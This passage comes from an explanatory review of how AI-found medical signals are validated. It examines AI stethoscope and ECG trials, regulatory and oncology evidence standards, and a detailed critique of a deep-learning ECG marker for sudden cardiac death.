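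The largest trial in the review found no clear effect on heart failure diagnoses. It covered 1.55 million patients of British general practices, some of which received stethoscopes with built-in AI. Practices with the stethoscopes diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (interval 0.86 to 1.02). The device itself is reasonably accurate. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* cites an AUC of 0.85 for an AI stethoscope in American patients. But the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let doctors decide when to use it. If they used it on 2% of typical patients and doubled the diagnoses among them, the overall rate would rise by only 2%, which is compatible with the result. The trial is therefore good evidence that handing out the stethoscopes achieves little, but it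 provides almost no evidence about whether acting on the signal helps patients.

Two reviews from the same year disagree because only one of them includes this trial. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, left it out and found that AI screening raised diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. Ong and colleagues included it and found no clear effect. Both reviews also include a Nigerian trial whose protocol gave everyone in the AI group a heart scan, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge. Extra scans would probably find more disease even without AI.

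### Why a trial can succeed and leave the signal unexplained

Randomising an alert shows what effect the alert has, but not what the model responded to, or even that the model was needed. Suppose a treatment lowers every patient's risk of death from 10% to 8%, and doctors aren't using it. If a model flags half of all patients at random and doctors treat them, the death rate will fall to 9%. The trial will be a success even though the alerts contain no information about the patients.

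Lin and colleagues' model did better than a coin flip because the patients it flagged as high-risk were more likely to die. But a model that relies on a shortcut could do that too. For example, a hospital might record heart traces from its 100 sickest patients with a bedside machine and from the other 900 with a fixed machine. Suppose that, without extra attention, 20 of the 100 would die and 18 of the 900. A model that recognises the bedside machine would flag the right 100 people, and if the extra attention prevented a quarter of their deaths, the model would save five lives.

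If the model were moved to a hospital with the same mix of patients, but where staff use whichever machine is nearest, it would flag 100 people at random. About four of them would otherwise die, and the same extra attention would save one. The first trial was right that the alert saved five lives, but that benefit would last only until the first hospital bought new machines.

Tsai and colleagues tested their model at their own hospital, and the mortality trial involved only two hospitals, so neither trial could have exposed a shortcut that its hospitals shared. This isn't evidence that either model used one. A trial could come closer to exposing a shortcut by adding a third group, whose doctors get the same number of alerts as the AI group, but chosen by age, pulse and blood pressure. If those alerts saved as many lives as the AI alerts, the hospital could do without the model. If the AI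 alerts saved more, the heart trace would be contributing something, but the earlier tests would still be needed to find out what.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Regulators ask different questions depending on how a developer plans to use the signal. A drug company that wants to use a biomarker in its trials can rely on one that the FDA has qualified. To get a biomarker qualified, its developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan for collecting the evidence, and finally the evidence itself, all for one stated context of use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a similar procedure. Its human medicines committee either advises on what evidence is missing or issues an opinion that the method is acceptable.

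In 2025 the EMA issued its first such opinion on an AI tool, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for fatty liver disease. The FDA qualified it later that year. AIM-NASH scores features that pathologists already look for, such as inflammation and scarring, and a pathologist checks its scores, so neither agency had to decide whether a signal doctors cannot see was genuine.

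The FDA decides separately whether a model can be sold to hospitals, by authorising it as a medical device. In 2025 it authorised Clairity Breast, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from an ordinary mammogram, and ArteraAI Prostate, from the company behind the prostate markers. Both went through the FDA's route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA authorised the prostate software to forecast how the cancer will develop. This prognostic claim doesn't require showing that men do better when doctors act on the forecast.

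Professional bodies are stricter about claims to guide treatment. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in 2025. ESMO sorts models by what they replace. A model that counts cells a pathologist could count needs the least evidence, and one that estimates a known biomarker indirectly, like the models that predict mutations from slides, needs more. New biomarkers need the most evidence, especially if they are meant to select a treatment, for which ESMO looks to randomised trials.

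For markers tested on stored samples from old trials, oncologists often follow criteria that Richard Simon, Soonmyung Paik and Daniel Hayes proposed in 2009. The samples must represent the trial's patients, the researchers must fix the test and the analysis beforehand, and a second, similar trial must confirm the result. Spratt and colleagues cite these criteria in support of their approach. Their validation used a model fixed in advance and slides from 1,594 of the trial's 1,974 men, but it covered only one trial.

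Trials of AI also have their own reporting standard, CONSORT-AI, which includes 14 AI-specific items. Ong and colleagues found that the typical heart trial reported 57% of them, and no trial reported all 14. Many didn't state which version of the algorithm they had used, so a hospital can't tell whether the version on sale is the one that worked in the trial.

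## A worked case: the ECG signal for sudden cardiac death

In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network could identify people at high risk of sudden cardiac death from an ordinary ECG, partly by using a pattern that cardiologists had never described. The journal also released the peer review file for the paper, *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, which contains the referees' objections and the team's replies. That file and news reports of the final paper give enough detail to apply the tests to the signal in order.

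An electrocardiogram (ECG) records small voltages between electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds. Its twelve leads show the same heartbeat from different angles. The tall spike in each beat appears as the electrical signal spreads through the heart's main pumping chambers. If that signal becomes too fast or chaotic, the chambers stop pumping properly, and the person can die within minutes. An implanted defibrillator detects these rhythms and stops them with a shock.

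*Ventricular Arrhythmias and Sudden Death* reports that guidelines recommend preventive treatment for people who have already had a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia or whose ejection fraction is below 35%. These criteria are poor at identifying who needs a defibrillator. Obermeyer (2025) told Congress in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* that two-thirds of defibrillators never fire, while hundreds of thousands of Americans die each year without one because no doctor suspected they were at risk.

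The proposed cause is damaged heart muscle, which both distorts the ECG trace and makes a fatal rhythm more likely over the next year. If so, the signal and the outcome share a cause, as in the earlier heart scar example. The signal would then be a genuine risk or prognostic biomarker, but this alone would not make it a predictive one.

### The Swedish data and the locked 40%

The team collected 441,614 ECGs from 187,677 patients in the Swedish region of Halland and linked them to death certificates. They divided the patients at random, keeping each patient's ECGs together. They trained the network on 30% of the patients, tested it on another 30%, and left the remaining 40% unopened. They told the editor that if the paper moved forward, they would retrain the network on the 60% already used, freeze it, and repeat the main analyses on the unopened 40%.

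There are therefore two sets of results. The referees discussed the first, and Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports the second.

| | Reviewed manuscript | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish ECGs in the test | 89,414 | 119,541 |
| AUC for sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| AUC for dangerous rhythms, US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
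| AUC for cardiac arrest, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| Share of Swedish ECGs flagged as high-risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden death within a year, flagged | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Sudden death within a year, low ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |

The network did no worse on the locked data, so the team had not simply tuned it to the first test set. The Swedish AUC may have risen because the final network was trained on twice as many patients. But the locked patients came from the same region as the others, so this test can't expose a shortcut.

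The reviewed results also depend on fewer people than the number of ECGs suggests. About 465 of the 89,414 ECGs preceded a sudden death within a year, and many came from the same patients. One table in the file lists 112 people who died suddenly, although its averages imply about 132. If each person had contributed a single ECG, the AUC would have a margin of error of 0.04 or 0.05. The reported interval, 0.810 to 0.862, has a margin of only about 0.026, so it is probably too narrow unless the team resampled whole patients when calculating it. Even an AUC of 0.79, near the bottom of the wider interval, would be far better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

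The referees did not ask whether the network could recognise the ECG machine or the ward, and the replies do not discuss it. A simple check would be to calculate the AUC separately for each machine and department.

### What the trace adds to age and ejection fraction

The team did report AUCs for patients grouped by ejection fraction. These are from the reviewed manuscript.

| Ejection fraction | ECGs | Sudden death within a year | AUC | Share flagged | Sudden death among flagged |
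|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% or less | 1,922 | 4.4% | 0.741 | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Above 35% | 17,631 | 0.8% | 0.736 | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| No measurement on record | 69,861 | 0.3% | 0.841 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The AUC is lower among patients with a measured ejection fraction, but it remains well above 0.5. The ECG therefore contains information that the ejection fraction does not.

Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, writes that ejection fraction failed to identify 86.1% of the network's high-risk patients, the final paper's most quoted figure. But many of those patients had no ejection fraction on record. In the reviewed data, the measurement was missing for more than half of the flagged ECGs, and an ultrasound might have identified some of those patients too. A better figure comes from flagged patients whose ejection fraction was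 measured and normal. Patient Care Online reports that 6.4% of them died suddenly within a year, a higher rate than among patients with a low ejection fraction.

The case for using the network to withhold a defibrillator is weaker. The team told the referees that patients with a low ejection fraction but no high-risk ECG "do quite well". But based on the figures in the table, about 3.1% of these patients died suddenly within a year, six times the average for the whole test set.

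The peer review file gives no AUC for age and sex alone, which is a bigger gap because age could account for a good part of the Swedish AUC. Cava Lab's *Benchmarking mortality risk prediction from electrocardiograms* (2025) compared ECG models that predict death from any cause. On one test set, a model given only patients' demographic details scored 0.79, while ECG models trained on two other collections scored 0.54 and 0.70.

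The closest comparison used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, in patients with a measured ejection fraction. The network and a simple formula based on ejection fraction, age and sex both scored 0.011. Almost any sensible model gets a low Brier score when the outcome is this rare, so the tie doesn't show that the two are equally good. This makes the missing AUC more important.

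### Deaths the signal should not predict

As a negative control, the team tested whether the network also predicted deaths not caused by dangerous rhythms. Its AUC for these deaths was 0.585, significantly lower than for arrhythmic arrests, and the team wrote that this "approaches random guessing".

But the 95% interval runs from 0.545 to 0.662, which excludes 0.5. The network therefore contains some information about non-arrhythmic death, perhaps because it also responds to age or general ill health. The signal isn't purely about rhythm, but this doesn't refute the claim, since a damaged heart makes people more likely to die of other things too.

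Some of this specificity also comes from how the network was trained. Its final score combines several predictions, one of which comes from comparing causes of death, so training rewarded the network for ignoring signs of illness that lead to other kinds of death. A low AUC on the control outcome shows that this training worked, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from a network trained only to predict sudden death. Running the control on the model's sudden-death prediction alone would show how much of the specificity came from the comparison.

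The control would also miss some shortcuts. Suppose a cardiology clinic uses a make of ECG machine that other clinics don't. Its patients are more likely than others to die of a heart rhythm problem, but perhaps no more likely to die of cancer. A network that recognised the machine would then predict arrhythmic deaths but not others, which is the pattern the team hoped to see from a genuine signal.

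### Three countries, three outcomes

The first referee mainly objected that the outside tests did not measure the same thing as the Swedish one. The Swedish outcome was sudden cardiac death recorded on a death certificate. The American data recorded dangerous rhythms, which can stop without killing anyone. In Taiwan, the researchers compared ECGs taken before a cardiac arrest with ECGs from other emergency patients, and fewer than 100 of the 4,107 preceded an arrest. The referee called these validations "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them.

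The team kept them in the paper, replying that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that each kind of specialist trusts a different one. Some cardiologists had doubted the death certificates but were reassured by the detailed case reviews in Taiwan. Those who implant defibrillators cared most about the arrhythmias in the American data, because those are what defibrillators treat.

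A doctor who knows that a patient had an abnormal ECG may be more willing to write "sudden cardiac death" on the death certificate, in which case the label would depend partly on the ECG. A dangerous rhythm caught on a monitor doesn't have this problem, so the American result makes it unlikely that the network has merely learned how doctors fill in certificates.

The referee is still right that the three AUCs can't show whether performance is stable. Dangerous heart rhythms are the only outcome that can be compared between two countries, and the network predicted them better in the US (AUC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743). The team suggested that Swedes are more uniformly healthy, which makes them harder to rank by risk, and that American hospitals record these rhythms more thoroughly because insurers pay more when a patient has them.

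The second referee asked how a hospital would choose a threshold without knowing the spread of risk among its patients. In response, the team applied the Swedish threshold, a predicted risk of 4%, to the American ECGs. It flagged 22.6% of them, compared with 1.8% in Sweden. The team attributed the difference to the higher risk of American patients, and 10.9% of those flagged did have a dangerous rhythm within a year.

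That may not be the whole explanation. The average predicted risk was nearly six times as high in the US as in Sweden (2.9% against 0.5%), but recorded dangerous rhythms were only about four times as common. If American hospitals also record these rhythms more thoroughly, the true difference in how often they occur is even smaller. The published figures also imply that, among ECGs not followed by a dangerous rhythm, the threshold flagged about 21% in the US and less than 2% in Sweden. The flagged Americans may have been sicker, but a difference between ECG machines could also have raised their scores. Recording the same patients on both kinds of machine would show whether it did.

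The model still ranked American ECGs well by risk. In the final paper, 29.1% of the 2.2% ranked riskiest preceded a dangerous rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% overall. A peculiarity of Swedish equipment is therefore unlikely to explain the signal, although a practice common to all three health systems still could.

### The slurred downstroke

To find out what the network was responding to, the team built a second network that generates heartbeat traces. Alex Schubert's code repository *ECG-SCD* identifies it as a variational autoencoder, which compresses a heartbeat into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the team started with a real low-risk patient's trace and altered it step by step until the first network rated it high-risk.

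Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, such as axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction of the heart's electrical signal. But the high-risk versions of the generated beats also showed a change that nobody had described. In a lead called aVL, which views the heart from the left shoulder, the normally sharp downstroke of the spike was slurred.

The team then measured the slurring without the network. If *v*<sub>t</sub> is the voltage at one instant and *v*<sub>t+1</sub> is the voltage at the next, the first difference, *v*<sub>t+1</sub> − *v*<sub>t</sub>, measures how steeply the trace is rising or falling. The second difference is the change from one first difference to the next, and measures how sharply the trace bends. A slurred stroke is less steep and bends less sharply.

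The first referee was surprised that a single lead mattered so much and asked how the others compared. The team calculated the same measurements in all twelve leads and trained a separate network on each. The table shows AUCs for five of the leads.

| Lead | First difference | Second difference | Network using only this lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| aVL | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| III | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
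| V5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| V3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| aVR | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Slurring was easiest to see in aVL, but it predicted death about as well in several other leads. The team said they had not expected this, and suggested that the cause is spread throughout the heart muscle. Part of the similarity arises because an ECG machine calculates aVL, aVR, aVF and III from leads I and II, so these six leads contain only two independent measurements. The result from V5, which has its own electrode on the chest, is better evidence of a widespread process.

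The measured slurring accounts for only a small part of the signal the network uses, and most of that signal is still unidentified. In lead aVL, slurring has an AUC of 0.58, about a quarter of the way from chance (0.50) to the full network's 0.84. In V3 and aVR, slurring predicts almost nothing, yet a network given either lead alone reaches 0.82, so it must be using something else. The team agrees that the measurements crudely capture one part of the signal, and values them mainly as a source of hypotheses.

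The second referee asked whether the slurring was just axis deviation. The team fitted a regression that included both, along with heart rate and the standard ECG intervals. In lead aVL, a first difference one standard deviation lower was associated with a rate of sudden death within a year that was 0.10 percentage points higher, compared with an overall rate of 0.52%. The effect of axis deviation was about the same size (0.08 points). The first difference remained significant in nine of the twelve leads.

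The second difference was not significantly associated with sudden death in aVL, and in three of the six leads where it was significant, the association was in the opposite direction. The slurring does seem to add information beyond axis deviation, but the evidence comes mostly from the first difference. The list of variables in the regression also omits age, so the slurring could still be partly a sign of age.

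The way an ECG is recorded could produce a very similar signal. ECG machines filter out electrical noise, and a strong filter rounds off sharp strokes. If staff recorded the sickest patients on machines with stronger filters, slurred downstrokes would predict death without reflecting anything in the heart. However, a filter should smooth every lead, and slurring in V2 and V3 was barely related to sudden death, which counts against this explanation. A direct test would be to record the same patients with several filter settings and see how much the measurements change.

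The proposed biological explanation is fibrosis, a scarring of the heart muscle that could disrupt its electrical signal. Scientific American reports that some high-risk patients had also had MRI scans, which showed subtle, widespread fibrosis. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from a measurement other than the ECG, but Obermeyer calls the link preliminary, and nobody has confirmed it with biopsies. Researchers would also need to compare the scans with those of unflagged patients of the same age.

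### Flagged patients who already had defibrillators

In the final paper, flagged patients with a defibrillator died 54.4% less often than expected. Dockrill and Patient Care Online both describe this as a reduction in sudden cardiac death. The estimate in the reviewed manuscript was a 60.3% reduction in deaths from any cause, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Patients were not randomised to receive defibrillators, so the expected risk comes from a regression with an interaction term, like the one used for the prostate markers. For a flagged patient with a defibrillator, the expected risk is the risk of an unflagged patient without one, plus the separate effects of being flagged and of having the device. The interaction is the difference between this expected risk and the observed risk.

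The second referee noticed that defibrillators seemed to increase the risk of sudden death in unflagged patients. The team explained that doctors give defibrillators to people they believe are in danger, often for reasons that neither the ECG nor the ejection fraction captures. So the regression's estimate for defibrillators reflects both the device's effect and the doctors' judgement.

That explanation is convincing, but it creates a problem for the main estimate. Suppose the defibrillator has no effect. Among unflagged patients, 0.4% of those without a device die suddenly, compared with 2.4% of those with one, a higher rate because doctors chose the patients in most danger. Among flagged patients, the rate is 7% with or without a device. The regression's expected rate for flagged patients with a device is the 0.4% baseline plus the differences associated with the device (2.0 points) and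 the flag (6.6 points), or 9.0%. The actual rate is only 7%, so the defibrillator appears to prevent 22% of the expected deaths despite having no effect.

This effect could account for the whole 54.4% only if about 8.8% of unflagged patients with a defibrillator died suddenly each year, which seems too many. But selection could also work in other ways. For example, doctors rarely implant a defibrillator in someone likely to die soon of another illness, which would make the device look better at preventing deaths from any cause.

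The team's best defence is that the same regression, run on patients with a low ejection fraction, estimated a benefit close to what randomised trials had found. That shows the method can give the right answer. But doctors choose those patients for treatment largely because of their ejection fraction, whereas no doctor knew which patients had a high-risk ECG. The selection, and the bias it causes, may therefore differ between the two groups.

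In Sweden, recorded dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of events as the predicted risk rose. The second referee also asked whether this meant that the highest-risk group included more deaths that a defibrillator could not have prevented. The team thought it more likely that these patients died before anyone could record the rhythm. In a simulation, testing the highest-risk tenth of patients about 10% less often was enough to reproduce the pattern. This shows that the team's explanation is possible but doesn't rule out the referee's, and the team says it added both to the paper.

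### Which tests the signal has passed

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate patients for training and testing | Passed | The team split by patient and locked away 40% |
| Traces of the machine or ward | Partly passed | Works on equipment in three countries, but no published comparison of machines within a hospital |
| Known variables | Partly passed | Adds to ejection fraction, but no published AUC for age and sex alone |
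| Control outcome | Partly passed | AUC of 0.585 for other deaths, helped by training on cause of death |
| Other populations | Partly passed | Ranks patients well, but the outcomes differ and scores are much higher in the US |
| Naming and measuring the feature | Partly passed | Slurring predicts death, but explains little of the network's accuracy |
| A biological route | Partly passed | Preliminary MRI evidence of fibrosis |
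| Benefit from treatment | Not yet run | No randomised trial of defibrillators in flagged patients |
| Replication by another team | Not yet run | None appears to have been published by early December 2026 |

The full result will be difficult to replicate because the Swedish data are private and the team has not released the trained network. The second referee was "disappointed" that the network was not released, since its weights do not identify any patient. The team said it would prefer to release them but was unsure how European privacy law applies. With the weights, anyone could repeat the Taiwanese part of the study, because those ECGs are public. The slurring is easier to check, because any hospital can calculate it from its own ECGs.

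The outside tests were not fully independent either. Dandelion Health, a company that Obermeyer co-founded, maintains the American data, and a non-profit founded by two of the study's authors hosts the Taiwanese data. Comparing the AUC with those of other groups' networks is a poor substitute for replication. Ahola, Vehkaoja and Hernesniemi warn in *Comparing Tree-Based, MLP, and CNN Models for ECG-Based Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction* that published models differ too much in design and testing for such comparisons to be reliable.

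Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who peer-reviewed the study for *Nature*, praised it in a commentary in the journal. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a centre for preventing cardiac arrest and was not involved in the study, told *Scientific American* that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose who gets a defibrillator.

Obermeyer's public statements have not always been as careful. He told Congress in the testimony, six months before the paper appeared, that hundreds of Americans would die sudden deaths "preventable with AI" before the hearing ended. Nobody has shown that using the network prevents deaths, and he accepts in a footnote to the same document that measuring an AI tool's effect on patients requires a randomised trial.

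The team is now working with the American health system Providence and a heart institute in Montana. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that doctors will notify patients with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. The patches should detect dangerous rhythms that ordinary care misses, which would help answer the second referee's question about unrecorded rhythms. They won't show whether flagged patients live longer without a randomised comparison group.

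For now, Obermeyer advises against getting a defibrillator because of the network's result alone, and suggests using the result to decide who needs further tests, such as an ultrasound. This makes sense for patients whose ejection fraction hasn't been measured. It is much less useful for flagged patients whose ejection fraction is already known to be normal. These are the patients the current rule misses, and another ultrasound would probably show a normal ejection fraction again.
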